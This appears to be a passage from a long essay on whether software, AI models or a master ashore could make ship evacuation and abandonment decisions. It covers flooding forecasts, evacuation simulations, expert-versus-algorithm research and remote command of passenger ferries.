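Software needs to know where people are to estimate how long an evacuation will take. SafePASS partners developed smart wristbands and lifejackets, along with changeable exit signs and routing that adapts to the emergency. With the wristbands and lifejackets, a crew could see that 40 people were still on a burning deck instead of inferring it from a count at the muster station. But a wristband can give the wrong location if its owner has left it in a cabin, and a lifejacket can't help locate people who haven't put one on.

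An agent-based evacuation model represents each person separately. It uses the deck plan and each person's starting position, response time and walking speed to calculate when each person arrives and where queues form. Modellers run it many times with different random values because no two musters are the same.

Some models simulate people moving from square to square on a grid. Others simulate free movement, which takes longer to compute but is more detailed. In the free-movement model of Chen and colleagues, each passenger accelerates towards a preferred walking speed within about half a second, adjusting their steps as the swaying deck pushes them off course. The best evidence on accuracy is still the SAFEGUARD trials, whose proposed standard allowed an error of 15% on a cruise ship and 45% on a ferry. The passengers in those trials were calm, and nobody was directing them using live information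 from a computer.

Ma, Gelenbe and Liu (2023), in *Impact of Network Delay and Decision Imperfections in IoT Assisted Cruise Ship Evacuation*, simulated what happens when that information arrives late. They modelled three decks of the cruise ship Yangtze Gold 7 as 346 points joined by 600 stretches of corridor and five of stairs, with one exit. The simulated passengers walked at 0.67 metres per second in good conditions and a tenth of that speed in the worst. Conditions changed every five seconds, and the system updated people's directions to match.

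Everyone had 30 minutes to reach the exit. This was the time left from the 60 minutes allowed before the ship capsized, after subtracting 5 for people to respond and 25 for boarding and launching the boats. The 60 minutes are the IMO's design limit and don't predict how long a damaged ship would take to capsize.

In the first test, directions at each point had a 10% chance of being out of date by one to five time steps. The average evacuation took longer as the delay grew to three steps, but longer delays did not slow it further. When Ma and colleagues varied the chance of a delay instead, the effect was greatest at 40%. They then varied the chance that people would ignore the directions and go a random way. This also did the most harm at 40%, but they describe the effect as tiny compared with that of late directions. When they combined the two problems, at 40% each and with a delay of three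 steps, evacuation times rose sharply. The paper shows the sizes of these effects only in charts.

The finding that delay matters more than human error should be read with some caution. Ma and colleagues tested delay while walking conditions kept changing, but held conditions constant when they tested errors. Late directions can do more harm when conditions change, so the two tests are not directly comparable. Some people got out faster with old directions because the new ones were not always the best. The study also modelled errors as random wrong turns, which is a poor model of behaviour such as a parent going back for a child.

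*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) describes a simulation of people leaving a university graduation ceremony, with a language model controlling each person's behaviour. The researchers first simulated only students, each acting independently. At the real event in May 2025, they saw that more than half of those attending were family or friends, and that the worst congestion formed near the family seats as students went to find their relatives. They redesigned the simulation to include families who sit, talk and move together, and three of the planners then judged that its ordinary crowd movement matched their experience. The ceremony was in a stadium and involved no emergency, so this does not replace Ma and colleagues' results. But ferry passengers also travel in families, and a model that moves them separately could miss the busiest corridor.

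### One flooding case from sensor to decision

Suppose a hole of 0.05 square metres, slightly smaller than a sheet of A4 paper, opens in a small ferry 4 metres below the surface. With a discharge coefficient of 0.6, about 16 cubic metres of water enter each minute. The ferry capsizes once 960 cubic metres have entered. If the flow stays constant as water spreads from room to room, that takes 60 minutes. (In reality the flow slows once water covers the hole from inside, and a full simulation would recalculate it.)

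The damaged room has 85 square metres of floor not taken up by machinery, so the water rises 19 centimetres a minute. Waves in the room disturb the gauge, and the software measures a rise of only 15 centimetres a minute. It therefore estimates a hole of 0.04 square metres, which is 20% too small, and predicts a capsize after 75 minutes instead of 60. If it had overestimated the hole by 20%, it would have predicted 50 minutes. Underestimating the hole therefore causes a larger error in time than overestimating it by the same amount, and it is more dangerous because the ship capsizes earlier than predicted.

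Pumps make the forecast more sensitive to errors in the estimated size of the hole. If they remove 6 cubic metres a minute, the ferry has 96 minutes, but the software predicts 141. The same 20% underestimate of the hole's size now produces a 47% error in the time, because the time depends on the small difference between water coming in and water going out. With a large enough underestimate, the software would predict that the pumps could keep the ferry afloat indefinitely.

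The time available for evacuation ends when the boats can no longer launch, which happens before the ship capsizes. Suppose that, without pumps, the list reaches 20 degrees, too steep to launch the boats, when 80% of the water has entered. That happens after 48 minutes, though the software predicts 60. If everyone needs 45 minutes to muster and leave, the screen shows a margin of 15 minutes when the real margin is 3. If the master waits 10 minutes for another report from the engine room, not everyone will have time to leave.

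A better display would also show the uncertainty. Suppose the software's typical error is 20% on the 60 minutes available and 15% on the 45 minutes needed to leave, and that the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped. The chance that time runs out before everyone has left is then about 14%. If the master waits 10 minutes and learns nothing, it rises to about 36%. These estimates are probably too low, because the two errors are not independent. A list that grows faster than expected shortens the time available and slows people down.

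Early estimates of the size of the damage can be wrong by far more than 20%. In one demonstration by Louvros and colleagues, the estimated length of the damage grew over ten updates from 5 metres to 53, the length of the breach in Costa Concordia. During the first five updates, the flooded rooms matched many cases in which the ship survived. By the seventh, survival and capsize were about equally likely. At the tenth, by two of the three measures, the ship had 20 to 30 minutes left. A master who trusted the early forecasts would have lost time when little was available.

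### What current systems show the master

SOLAS requires large passenger ships covered by the safe return to port rules to have a stability computer for use after flooding or access to equivalent support ashore. The rule first applied to ships built from 2014, and amendments in force since January 2020 extend it to older ones. The MASS Code's stability chapter calls for similar support on autonomous cargo ships. The other systems do more than SOLAS requires.

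| System | Status | What it provides | Does it recommend abandonment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onboard stability computer | In use | Final floating position and remaining stability | No |
| Shore-based stability support | In use | Calculations and advice from naval architects | The software does not, but the experts can give advice |
| NAPA Emergency Computer | In use | Three-hour flooding forecast and a colour for severity | No, it informs the crew |
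| Vessel TRIAGE | Scale for describing a ship in distress | Green, yellow, red or black | No |
| FLARE | European research project | Methods for assessing flooding risk before and after an accident | No, it informs |
| SafePASS | European research project | Chance of survival, time to capsize and tools for guiding passengers | No, it informs the decision to evacuate |

Shore-based experts can consider options that a busy crew might miss. After the cruise ship Sally Albatross grounded in 1994, specialists ashore concluded that its stability was critical. Tugs moved it to shallow water, and everyone got off safely. But IMO guidance allows up to an hour for shore-based support to start. An hour after Costa Concordia hit the rocks, it was already listing by more than 10 degrees. The ferry European Gateway lost stability so quickly after a collision that even an onboard forecast would have helped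 little.

NAPA Emergency Computer combines data from flooding and door sensors with a model of the particular ship. Siltanen says it is meant to improve decisions on board, not to replace the people who make them. In NAPA's account of a simulated collision that floods two compartments of a cruise ship, the system raises an alarm, forecasts the flooding and gives the ship a colour grade. These descriptions come from the supplier, not from independent tests.

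The colours come from Vessel TRIAGE, which is based on hospital triage, where staff sort patients by urgency. Green is the least serious grade and black the most. A single colour is easy to pass on to a rescue centre that has no stability experts, but it doesn't show how close the ship is to the next grade. It also doesn't account for conditions for the lifeboats, so the best decision could differ between two red ships if one is beside a quay and the other is in a storm with rescue six hours away.

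FLARE concentrated on the risk from flooding. *Real-time flooding risk evaluation for ship-to-ship collisions based on first principles* describes FLARE's aim of using direct physical calculations at every stage from a ship's design to its operation. As part of this work, Ruponen, Montewka and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for onboard assessment and monitoring of flooding risk*, developed a way to warn crews before an accident how much danger they add by leaving watertight doors open. If the crew then close the doors in time, the warning could help the people aboard more than a perfect forecast after a collision.

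### When the damage reaches the sensors

The damage that floods a compartment can also break its gauge, cut the gauge's cable or cause a blackout, as on Costa Concordia. Batteries can keep a computer running, but it still needs readings from the damaged part of the ship.

A failed sensor is most dangerous when the software treats the missing reading as a dry compartment. Suppose the ferry in the example has a second hole of the same size in a compartment whose gauge has failed. Water enters twice as fast, so the ferry has 30 minutes, but the software still predicts 60 even if it measures the first hole perfectly. A safer design would mark the compartment as unknown and show two forecasts, one assuming it is dry and one assuming it is flooding.

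The ship's movement provides a partial check. If it sinks lower or lists more than the known water can explain, there must be water somewhere else. Software can estimate the damage from draught, trim and list alone, which suits older ships with few gauges. But several combinations of holes and flooded rooms can produce the same list, so the estimate is more useful as a warning than as a full diagnosis. Time-domain systems also correct themselves to some extent, because each new forecast starts from the latest measurements.

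On a conventional ship, the crew can supply some of the missing information. Louvros and colleagues designed their inputs to let a sailor enter roughly where the hole is and how long it looks. The sailor may also be wrong. When the Norwegian frigate Helge Ingstad was sinking, the crew used a stability chart based on one continuous stretch of damage, but the real damage was in separate places. A crewless ship would have nobody to send below, so it would need more gauges, separate cable routes and cameras that work in the dark.

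Evacuation systems have similar weaknesses. Wristbands and exit signs depend on a network that may be damaged. Ma and colleagues also point out that a surge of messages in an emergency can delay the directions people need. An exit sign that loses its connection may keep pointing to stairs that have filled with smoke. A designer could make the sign go dark after a few seconds without an update, but passengers would then need a crew member or a fixed sign to follow.

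## Can an algorithm's assessment replace a person's?

Software could take over two different jobs from the master: estimating what will happen to the ship, and deciding what the people aboard should do about it. Suppose a program estimates a 6% chance of losing the ship. On the illustrative figures used earlier, that justifies leaving in the reference case, where the threshold is 2%, but not in a storm with rescue hours away, where the threshold is 10%. Even a master who trusted the estimate completely would therefore still have to decide whether to abandon ship.

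### The case for software

Software can update a flooding forecast every few minutes while the master is also dealing with the engine room, the coastguard and the company. It can weigh readings from dozens of gauges and doors at once, and it gives the same answer to the same readings at any hour. It also isn't subject to the embarrassment, career concerns or fear of death that might lead a master to delay an order or leave the bridge early.

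On the Costa Concordia, the general alarm sounded 32 minutes after the master knew that three compartments had flooded. Software with the authority to sound the alarm could have removed that delay. The accident is therefore a better argument for letting software decide when to sound the alarm in the master's place than for letting it assess the damage.

The drawback of consistency is that a bad setting in a popular program endangers every ship that uses it, rather than the one ship a bad master would endanger.

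Some mariners also see fear as an advantage. Seaways' *MASS*, an article from the Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, calls self-preservation a major safety element in the master's decisions. Its examples are masters who refuse to leave port in bad weather and offshore vessels that return to base because the master is worried about the people aboard. In both examples, what is safe for the master is safe for everyone else. In an evacuation, the master's safety can conflict with the passengers' safety because someone has to stay and help them off, which the Sewol's captain did not do. Self-preservation is probably a better guide to whether to sail than to when to order people to abandon ship.

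Psychologists have made the broadest argument for formulas over human judgement. In shipping, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) argue in *Foundation models on the bridge* that AI models that interpret images can handle unusual scenes that would otherwise need a person. But they propose this only for the short interval before a remote operator takes over, and the operator can override the system at any moment.

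Many seafarers are wary of going further. *Operationalizing COLREGs in SMART ship navigation* (Weber, Aylward and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2018 Nautilus Federation survey of almost 1,000 maritime professionals, in which 85% saw unmanned, remotely controlled ships as a threat to safety at sea. 84% also saw automation as a threat to seafaring jobs, so worries about work may have influenced their views on safety. More than 60% still thought automation could make parts of the industry safer if companies introduced it slowly and paid attention to how people work with it.

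### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human forecasts, mostly by clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical models. The studies covered outcomes such as academic success and violence. The models used only some of the information the psychologists had, yet they were more accurate in almost every case.

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, recount this work and a later study by Goldberg that helps explain it. Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from personality tests, then built a statistical model of how each clinician weighed the test scores. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each model used only the clinician's own rule, but did better because it applied that rule the same way every time.

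The largest comparison that Kahneman and Klein discuss is a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine. Formulas did better in 63 studies, people in eight, and there was no real difference in the other 65. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl describe formulas as almost invariably equal or superior to human judgement. That is accurate, but the two were roughly equal in nearly half of the studies.

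The evidence for formulas is weaker in medical diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that such rules were rarely superior to clinicians' judgement in the limited research available. Rules that missed fewer diagnoses than clinicians usually gave more healthy people a false positive, and no rule made fewer of both errors. Software that predicts whether a ship will survive faces the same trade-off between missing a sinking and raising a false alarm.

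Neither set of results clearly applies to ships. Grove and colleagues left out studies of nonhuman outcomes, such as horse races and the weather, and whether a hull stays afloat is a nonhuman outcome. The studies also compared formulas with people on real cases, whereas developers have tested flooding software mostly against other simulations. Finally, the studies compare predictions, and a hospital with a formula that predicts which patients will become violent must still decide which of them to release.

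### Whether masters or software can learn this decision

Kahneman and Klein agree on two conditions for reliable intuition, although Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition fails and Klein much of his studying experts whose intuition works. The situation must offer cues that predict what happens next, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

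Klein's fire commanders usually met both conditions. They had more than a decade of experience with real and imagined fires, and could often recognise what kind of fire they faced. They thought of one plausible action rather than comparing several, ran through it mentally, and changed it if they saw a problem. Kahneman and Klein report that managers of offshore oil installations, the closest of their examples to a ship's master, decide in a similar way.

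A master facing an evacuation probably meets the first condition in part. Rising water and a growing list are good cues, though a fire behind a closed door gives weaker ones. The second condition is harder to meet, because few masters order a real abandonment. Drills teach the procedure, but they cannot show whether the decision to leave was right. Feedback from real emergencies can also mislead, since waiting too long usually causes no harm. Kahneman and Klein describe an extreme case, a doctor who predicted which patients would develop typhoid and checked by feeling their tongues. He did not wash his hands, so he infected the patients and made his predictions come true.

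Experience in other parts of the job does not make up for this lack of practice. Kahneman and Klein note that professionals are often expert at some of their tasks and not at others, and that confidence is a poor sign of being right. A master with 30 years of excellent ship handling may be nearly a beginner at judging when to abandon ship. Simulators could provide the missing practice, but the master would then learn from much the same simulated accidents as the software.

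The first column below lists the five conditions that Kahneman and Klein accept as necessary for algorithms, and the other columns apply them to flooding.

| Condition | Forecasting how a flooded ship will float | Deciding whether to abandon it |
|---|---|---|
| The designers know which variables matter | Largely, if sensors show which doors are open | Only partly, because passengers, crew and boats matter too |
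| There is a reliable, measurable outcome | Yes, the ship floats or it doesn't | Partly, because nobody sees the result of the other choice |
| There are many similar cases | Thousands of simulated ones, few real ones | Very few, with no agreed right answers |
| The benefit justifies the cost | Plausibly, on large passenger ships | Unclear |
| Conditions will not soon make the algorithm obsolete | Yes, if engineers update the model when the ship changes | Less so, because crews, equipment and rescue services change |

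The case for using an algorithm is much stronger for the forecast than for the decision. Kahneman and Klein expect algorithms to clearly outperform people in two situations. The first, which the forecast resembles, is a highly predictable environment where people fail mainly through lapses of attention. Their example is the automatic transport systems in airports. In the second, the cues are too weak for people to detect or use consistently. A fire at sea may be like that, but software needs many cases to learn weak cues, and there are few real ones.

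### What the model does not contain

A program can use only what its designers put in and what its sensors measure. It may have no input for a jammed lifeboat winch, a crew member who has gone back for a friend, or a chief engineer whose voice conveys much more worry than the written report. The master can consider all of these, though not always well.

The strongest example of such knowledge in Kahneman and Klein comes from nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit. They could tell that babies were developing dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the cues they were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. A few cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a formula based on adult patients would have been wrong about those cues.

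Supporters of software can use the same example, because the researchers turned the nurses' cues into a training programme. Once people can describe a cue, engineers can try to measure it. But the nurses had seen many sick babies and could find out within days who had been right. Interviews with masters would produce plenty of stories about abandonment, but few in which anyone could check the judgement.

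People also misjudge unfamiliar damage. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural supports had unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. A good expert can at least notice that a case fits no familiar pattern, slow down and look for another explanation. A flooding program without such a check will produce a forecast even for damage unlike anything in its training data, and that forecast may look as precise as any other. Christensen and colleagues' system has a check of this kind. A fast monitor flags camera images that differ from previous experience, and a slower AI model interprets the scene only when an image is flagged. They tested the monitor on only a few examples, but a similar warning would be useful on a flooding display.

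### Recent tests of AI models

The test by Christensen and colleagues is the closest of these to a maritime emergency. They gave vision-language models, which interpret images as well as text, 40 harbour scenes containing hazards such as a nearby fire or a flag that warns of divers. Each model had to either hold the boat's position or choose one cautious manoeuvre from a numbered set already limited to open water. Human judges marked which manoeuvres were acceptable and which was best. The researchers ran each model three times and took the majority answer.

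The models' choices matched the judges' more often than those of simple rules, such as keeping course or steering for the most open water. In the fire scenes, the models also kept the boat farther from the fire. Models that answered in under 10 seconds interpreted the scenes nearly as well as slower ones. But the menu contained only manoeuvres that another program had already checked, so the test does not show how well a model would generate the options itself. Moving a short distance away from someone else's fire is also much easier to reverse than launching the lifeboats.

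Cargo rules proved harder. Thomas, Shum and colleagues (2026) put 1,678 questions to 13 language models in *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance*. Some were multiple choice, some needed written answers, and others asked for an entry in the official list of dangerous goods or for the relevant rule. The best model scored higher than human practitioners on the multiple-choice questions. All the models were weakest on recalling the text of the rules, on where to stow dangerous cargo and on which substances to keep apart.

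A master with a burning container would want to know those things about the cargo around it. Thomas and colleagues conclude that no current model should make decisions about dangerous goods unaided. Six of the seven authors work for a company that trains people in these rules, and many of the questions come from the company's platform, so an independent repeat would be valuable. Newer models may do better, and the test is meant to be repeated as models change.

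*Llamarine* (2025) describes an open-source model trained on maritime textbooks and research. Its developers, at the company Aitomatic, report that it reasons about navigation more accurately than general-purpose models, based on a benchmark of maritime decisions that they also created. The training covered collision avoidance, route planning and regulations, none of which involves judging when a ship is lost.

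Other researchers use language models to predict what people will do in an emergency, rather than to work out what they should do. *From Perceptions to Decisions* (2025) tested predictions of whether residents would leave during wildfires. For the Marshall fire, a language model using direct inference was correct about 72% of the time. On a five-point scale of how threatened people felt, the model did better with middle scores than with the highest and lowest, although people at the extremes are the most likely to flee at once or ignore a warning. *LLM-Driven Personalities for Decision Making in Emergency Simulations* (2026) gave simulated office workers different personalities and had a language model choose whether each would evacuate, stay or panic.

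None of these five projects used a model to judge whether people should abandon a ship. A fair test would give masters and software the same minute-by-minute reports of flooding or fire, and score both on when they called the muster and when they ordered people to leave. It would also need an agreed way to weigh a needless evacuation against a late one.

### How settings change what an algorithm does

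Two programs with the same information and the same aim can still act differently because someone gave them different settings. Weber, Sanchez-Heres and Sjöblom (2023) showed this for collision avoidance in *COLREG 2*. They worked mainly with Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring, software from Wärtsilä that is meant to suggest changes of course or speed to a navigator. In a simulator, they let the software carry out its own suggestions.

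The researchers set the software to act 18, 12, 6 or 3 minutes before the closest approach to another ship, in the same traffic each time. With later starts, the software suggested different kinds of manoeuvre rather than a sharper version of the same turn.

Another setting was the safety domain, the zone around a ship that other vessels should stay out of. When a fast ship with a small domain overtook a slower one with a large domain, both kept recalculating, and they eventually passed at close range. The overtaken ship never held its course and speed in these simulations, although it normally should under the collision rules.

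Weber and colleagues also ran three scenarios, each with three ships, that human navigators had handled in an earlier study. The human tracks were orderly, even though people differ in experience and in how they interpret the rules. Some combinations of the program's settings gave similar tracks, while others gave erratic ones. The researchers compared the tracks by eye and tested few settings, all in calm water with good visibility. The results show that a program's behaviour can depend heavily on numerical settings that its users may never see, but they don't show that people are generally better at avoiding collisions.

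The equivalent setting for abandonment would be the threshold at which the algorithm gives the instruction to abandon ship. Two identical ferries with the same flooding could receive opposite instructions because one company had set the threshold at 2% and the other at 10%.

A program that constantly recalculated the risk could also keep changing its decision about whether to abandon ship. In one crossing test, the software on the first ship kept switching between treating the second ship as dangerous and treating it as safe. Similarly, an abandonment program with a 2% threshold would reverse its decision twice if its risk estimate went from 2.1% to 1.8% to 2.3%. A ship can return to its old course, but a crew cannot start and stop an evacuation each time the estimate changes. The program would need another rule, such as waiting until the risk had stayed above the threshold for several minutes,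 and the choice of how long to wait could also lead to deaths.

### False alarms

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if the event it is meant to detect is rare enough. The two cases below use illustrative figures. In the first, the software monitors every voyage, and one voyage in 100,000 requires abandoning the ship. The software detects 99% of these voyages and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the rest. In the second, the software runs only after people have confirmed an emergency, and one emergency in 10 requires abandoning the ship. It again detects 99% of these, but raises a false alarm in 10% of the rest.

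| | Every voyage | Confirmed emergencies only |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 10,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Cases that need an abandonment | 100 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 99 | 99 |
| False alarms | About 10,000 | 90 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | About 1% | About 52% |

The false-alarm rate is 100 times higher in confirmed emergencies, yet an alarm there is about 50 times more likely to be right, entirely because real cases are more common. Meehl thought clinicians did badly partly because they ignored such background rates.

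A ferry that made 10 crossings a day with the first detector would have three or four false alarms a year and, on average, one real alarm every 27 years. Its crew would soon stop believing the alarm. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could give a false alarm on only about one voyage in 100,000.

The software's orders to leave would be right 52% of the time, far above the reference threshold of 2%. With 1,000 people on each ship and the same death rates as before, the 90 needless evacuations would cause about 900 deaths, while the 99 correct ones would save about 48,500 people compared with staying until the ship was lost. This overstates the software's benefit, since a master would have ordered many of the same evacuations without it. The software should be compared with a master's own rates of missed cases and false alarms, which nobody has measured.

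The detector's reliability matters as much when it raises no alarm as when it raises one. In the second case, only about one in 800 emergencies without an alarm would need an abandonment, well below the 2% threshold. Existing software is less reliable. In testing, the survival model in Louvros's thesis missed about a third of the ships that did not survive. If it performed the same way in these 1,000 emergencies, about 4% of the ships it classified as safe would still be lost.

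In the reference case, that model could not settle the choice between leaving now and staying to the end. Leaving would be safer whether it predicted survival or loss, because the estimated risk would be above the 2% threshold either way. In a storm with a 10% threshold, the same model would be useful, since a prediction of survival would lower the estimated risk from 10% to 4%. Whether a forecast is accurate enough therefore depends partly on the threshold.

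### Whether passengers would obey a machine

On the Sewol, many passengers obeyed the crew even though the instruction was wrong, but there is little direct evidence about how passengers respond to orders from a machine. Christensen and colleagues cite a simulator study in which participants trusted a conversational system for ship's radio less than a human officer, but talking over the radio is very different from telling passengers to leave a warm lounge for a liferaft at night. The wildfire results are also a reason not to rely on simulated passengers, since the language model was worst at predicting the strongest and weakest reactions.

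Software giving orders could speak to each passenger in a language they understand, and it would not sound frightened. But passengers may want to ask why they have to leave, or say that they can't climb a ladder, and they may watch the crew to see whether the danger is real. Anyone who has sat through several false alarms has good reason to wait for a crew member.

Distrust would also make the software's forecasts less accurate. If a program assumes that everyone starts moving within five minutes, but a quarter of the passengers wait for a human to confirm the order, it will underestimate the time required and give the order too late. Much of this problem disappears if a person gives the order based on the machine's estimate, provided the passengers can see or hear that person.

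### Should a machine make a life-and-death decision?

Some people would object to software ordering them to abandon ship even if its judgement were more accurate than a master's. They might object that nobody would answer for the decision, or that a person sent into danger deserves a decision from someone who understands what it means to die and who can listen. A passenger with a bad heart can plead with an officer to be allowed to wait for the helicopter, but software can make that exception only if a designer thought of it in advance.

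Keeping a human in charge when software would decide better also leads to deaths. Suppose masters' decisions lead to 500 deaths across 100 emergencies, and software given the same information would have led to 300. Keeping the masters in charge would then result in 200 more deaths, and the people who died would gain nothing from having had a human decide. Grove and Meehl rebut common objections to using formulas for predictions about patients and others, and the same reasoning extends to ships.

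People also decide more in the automated version than the objection suggests, because someone has to choose the threshold. They can do so in an office, with time to argue about it and no immediate danger. A fixed rule can also be fairer. Kahneman and Klein argue that algorithms reduced the improper influence of gender and race on personal loan decisions. A frightened officer may similarly favour some passengers over others. But the people in the office may be thinking about the company's costs, and passengers will probably never hear what they chose.

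The objection is hard to defend as an absolute ban. Passengers on automatic airport trains trust their lives to machines, and few would feel safer if a tired driver took over. But the trains run on fixed tracks in conditions that engineers understand well. The figures of 500 and 300 deaths are invented, and no comparable record exists for abandonment. Until one does, the reply shows only what would follow if software were better.

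Even if evidence showed that software was as accurate as a master, it would still be reasonable to prefer the master, who can explain an order to abandon ship and make exceptions. If the software were more accurate, the harder question would be how many extra deaths to accept to keep the decision with the master, and people who agree on all the facts could answer it differently.

### Replacing the estimate without replacing the decision

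The moral objection to handing people's lives to a machine hardly applies when a master uses a program to estimate how a flooded ship will settle. A master who refuses to look at a better forecast is harder to excuse than one who overrules it for a good reason.

Software is already well suited to calculating a flooded ship's stability. Nobody can work out by eye how the water in three compartments changes it, but the physics is regular enough for a program to do it well when its inputs are right. Software is less suited to predicting the time to capsize or the spread of a fire behind closed doors, and less suited still to predicting whether the passengers will cooperate. For now, the master has to combine a good stability calculation with rough judgements about the rest.

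Replacing the whole decision would require all of those estimates, together with a threshold for every combination of weather, passengers and distance to rescue. In the collision tests by Weber, Aylward and colleagues, 19 navigators used the Wärtsilä software in a simulator and treated it as an adviser. They could pick one of its suggestions and then change the manoeuvre as the other ships moved. A master can treat a flooding forecast in the same way, for example by accepting its figure for the list but allowing less time because a lifeboat is out of action. (A master can also lean too heavily on such a forecast.)

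Estimates are also much easier to check than decisions. During every minor flooding, a program can predict the water level half an hour ahead, and the crew can see whether it was right without anyone leaving the ship. If companies shared those results, they could learn within a few years how far to trust the forecasts for different kinds of damage. Decisions to abandon ship will remain too rare for that kind of record, and even a perfect record of forecasts would not determine whether a company should set the threshold at 2% or 10%.

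## What changes when the person in command is ashore?

A company can keep a human master but station that person ashore. The MASS Code recommends having a master aboard whenever there are people on the ship, but the operators of the passenger ferry MF Estelle want to run it from a control room. A crewless cargo ship that picked up survivors would also have people aboard and its master ashore. In both cases, the person who may have to order an evacuation would follow the emergency on screens.

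*Emergency Response for Uncrewed MASS Passenger Ferries* (Costa, Bram and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise aboard the ferry Estelle in Stockholm that combined a man overboard, a battery fire, an evacuation and a loss of control. One operator acted as remote master, three members of the city's fire department served as rescuers, and three researchers played passengers. Estelle has no control room ashore yet, so the operator worked from the ferry's own bridge with the windows covered, using only video from four cameras, the thruster controls, and a chart overlaid with lidar data (laser measurements of nearby objects).

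### What does not reach the control room

| What a master aboard has | What it can reveal | What could replace it ashore |
|---|---|---|
| Smell | Overheated wiring, before anyone sees smoke | Gas and smoke detectors |
| Heat | A door that is too hot to open | Temperature sensors and thermal cameras |
| Motion | A slow roll, which can mean that the ship is losing stability | Motion sensors |
| Sound | A pump that has stopped, or people shouting | Microphones, if somebody listens to them |
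| Sight of the passengers | Fear, injuries, people going the wrong way | Cameras, except in smoke and blind spots |
| Someone to send | Whether an alarm is false, and what is behind a door | On a crewless ship, perhaps a passenger |

Motion is probably the easiest of these to replace. A ship's roll period is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of its metacentric height, a standard measure of stability at small angles. If flooding cuts that height to a quarter, each roll takes about twice as long, and an experienced master may feel the ship pause before it rolls back. A sensor can time the rolls more precisely than a person, but somebody still has to notice the reading and understand it.

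Having nobody aboard to send to check an alarm is harder to make up for. In *Analysing the Need for Safety Crew Onboard Autonomous Passenger Ships*, Holte and Wennersberg (2023) sorted the tasks in the safety instructions for two Norwegian ferry services by who or what could do them. They assigned recognising false alarms to the control centre and inspecting the fire to crew aboard. On a ferry without crew, the control centre would have to judge the alarm without that inspection.

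Cameras can also miss things that a person on deck would see. Bram, Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Reframing Procedures and Teamwork for Man Overboard (MOB) Scenarios*, ran three drills on Estelle with three mariners. In one, a mariner steering from the blacked-out bridge struggled to find the casualty on the camera feeds, even in full daylight and fairly good weather. The lidar, which can pick up birds, missed it too. The "casualty" was a lifejacket, and the mariners thought a real person would have been easier to see. They worked around the problem by having a second mariner, who had stayed on deck, call out the bearing and distance, which nobody could have done on a crewless ferry.

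As both teams acknowledge, their exercises probably understate what a master ashore would lose, because the "remote" operator could feel the ferry move. Better workstations may restore part of it. According to Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design*, researchers at the Norwegian university NTNU took seven rounds of design to build one that makes operators feel connected to the vessel. But adding more information can also overwhelm the operator. Arholm (2019), in *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, cites a study that used interviews with six bridge officers to list 165 pieces of information a shore centre might need, more than anyone could take in during a fire.

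### What a master gains by being ashore

The operator in Costa and colleagues' exercise felt much calmer than when acting as captain in routine safety drills, and thought the distance could make it easier to think clearly. This is one person's impression of a staged emergency on a warm day with light winds. But the effect is plausible, because a master ashore isn't seasick, won't inhale smoke and doesn't have to plan an escape. If the connection to the ship holds, command also continues until the last person is off, which did not happen on the Costa Concordia or the Sewol.

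A master ashore can also be better rested. Exhaustion affected decisions on El Faro, but a control centre can change its staff every eight hours. Arholm describes a proposal from MUNIN, a European research project on uncrewed ships, for a chain of centres around the world that would pass ships along so that everyone worked in daylight. But every transfer would give the ship to someone who had just started watching it.

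A commander ashore could have specialists in the same room. Shore-based stability support for a conventional ship may take up to an hour to start, while a naval architect in the control centre could begin at once. But the company would have to pay for a naval architect to be on duty through the night, and it may not do so if the centre is meant to save on crew.

Contact with rescuers was good at the start of the Stockholm exercise. Later the operator had to follow the ferry, the radio, the rescue organisations and the passengers at once, and complained of "too many external links". A master on a large ship faces the same demands but has officers to share them with. The firefighters were also short of attention, because they are already talking to several parties on the way to an emergency. A control room can therefore send them far more detail than they can use.

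### Does danger make a master careful?

If self-preservation makes masters careful, as Seaways argues, moving the master ashore weakens or removes a safeguard. The article adds that no two emergencies are the same, that help may be far away on the open sea, and that frightened people need empathy, which is hard to provide through technology. It would allow exceptions near the coast, where the authorities have quantified the risks and rescue is close.

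In an evacuation, however, a frightened master may leave too early, as most of one Fastnet crew wanted to do, or may refuse to believe the ship is lost. The masters of the Costa Concordia and the Sewol shared their passengers' danger, yet neither ordered them off in time.

Abramowicz-Gerigk and Burciu argue in *Situational Awareness in Autonomous Shipping Ship Domain in Remote MASS Operation* that remote operators will be more cautious than a master aboard, and they expect them to keep other ships further away. They reason that operators with an incomplete picture will be uneasy, that fear makes a risk seem larger than it is, and that people feel losses more strongly than gains. They did not test this in an experiment. The point about losses comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of risky choices, which also predicts that people facing a certain loss will gamble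 to avoid it. An order to abandon ship comes close to accepting a certain loss, so the theory could equally predict that a master ashore will wait too long.

The Stockholm operator warned that remote command could feel "a little like a video game" when the signs of danger are weak, which gives some support to the worry in Seaways. Costa and colleagues suggest stronger alerts. These might restore a sense of urgency, but they wouldn't give the operator a personal stake in the outcome.

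A master ashore is in no danger from the fire or the lifeboats, so their own safety gives them no reason to favour either staying or abandoning ship. They may still fear blame, prosecution or losing their job. A company has more influence over these fears than over the fear of drowning, and could punish masters who order abandonment early or protect them. It is not known whether masters decide better when they are in danger themselves, and simulator studies can only partly answer this because participants know they are safe.

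### How long it takes to take over

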